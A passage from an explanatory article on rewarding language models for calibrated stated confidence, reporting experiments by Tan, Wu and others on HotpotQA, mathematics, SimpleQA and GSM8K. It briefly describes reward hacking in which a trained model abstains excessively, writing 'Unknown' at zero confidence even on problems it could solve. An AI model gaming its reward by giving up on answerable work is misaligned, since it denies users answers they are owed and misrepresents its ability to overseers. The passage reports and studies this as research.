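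Tan and colleagues tested these rewards on a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed two source documents per question at random, making some questions much harder. The results are accuracies for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness minus Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
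| Correctness plus log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

As the theory predicts, the last two rewards made the model give up most often on hard questions, sometimes by writing "Unknown" with a confidence of zero. Tan and colleagues call this reward hacking, but it could also be called abstention, since under a penalty of L = 1 the model should also decline when it is less than 50% sure. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, though, both rewards drove accuracy to practically zero, even on easy problems that the model could solve more than half the time and so should have answered.

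#### Training on a stated threshold

Wu and colleagues tried open rubrics as a training method, choosing a random threshold for each training question and stating it in the prompt. The model's rate of abstention hardly changed with the stated threshold, and it declined to answer too often even when errors carried no penalty. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) reports a method that does adapt to stated thresholds, and criticises fixed penalties for building one attitude to risk into the model.

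Wu and colleagues had more success with the averaged score. On 100 very hard mathematics problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained on correctness alone had an accuracy of 36.1% and a calibration error of 0.56. Training on correctness minus Brier score gave 39.5% and 0.18. The improvement carried over only partly to SimpleQA, on which the model had not trained. Its calibration error fell from 0.82 to 0.46, similar to Gemini 2.5 Pro's, but it answered only 5.8% of the questions correctly. It would have been far better calibrated if it had stated 6% confidence for every answer.

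#### Which confidence the reward calibrates

A proper score in the reward applies only to the confidence that the model writes. Suppose a question has two possible answers with a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. Under RLCR, the first earns 0.49 on average if the model honestly states 70%, and the second earns 0.09 if it honestly states 30%. A model that gives the first answer with probability π therefore expects

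0.49π + 0.09(1 − π)

This is highest when π is 1, so training still pushes the model to give the same answer every time. Someone who asks the question ten times could get the first answer every time, each with a stated confidence of 70%. The stated confidence is calibrated, but the agreement among the samples suggests certainty, as it would after training on correctness alone.

Supervised fine-tuning after reinforcement learning acts directly on the model's probabilities, and it greatly improved a chat model's calibration in *Know When You're Wrong*. In that paper, fine-tuning on the original solutions to GSM8K reduced the model's accuracy on that test from 92.5% to 83.1%, while fine-tuning on correct solutions that the model had written itself raised it to 94.6%.
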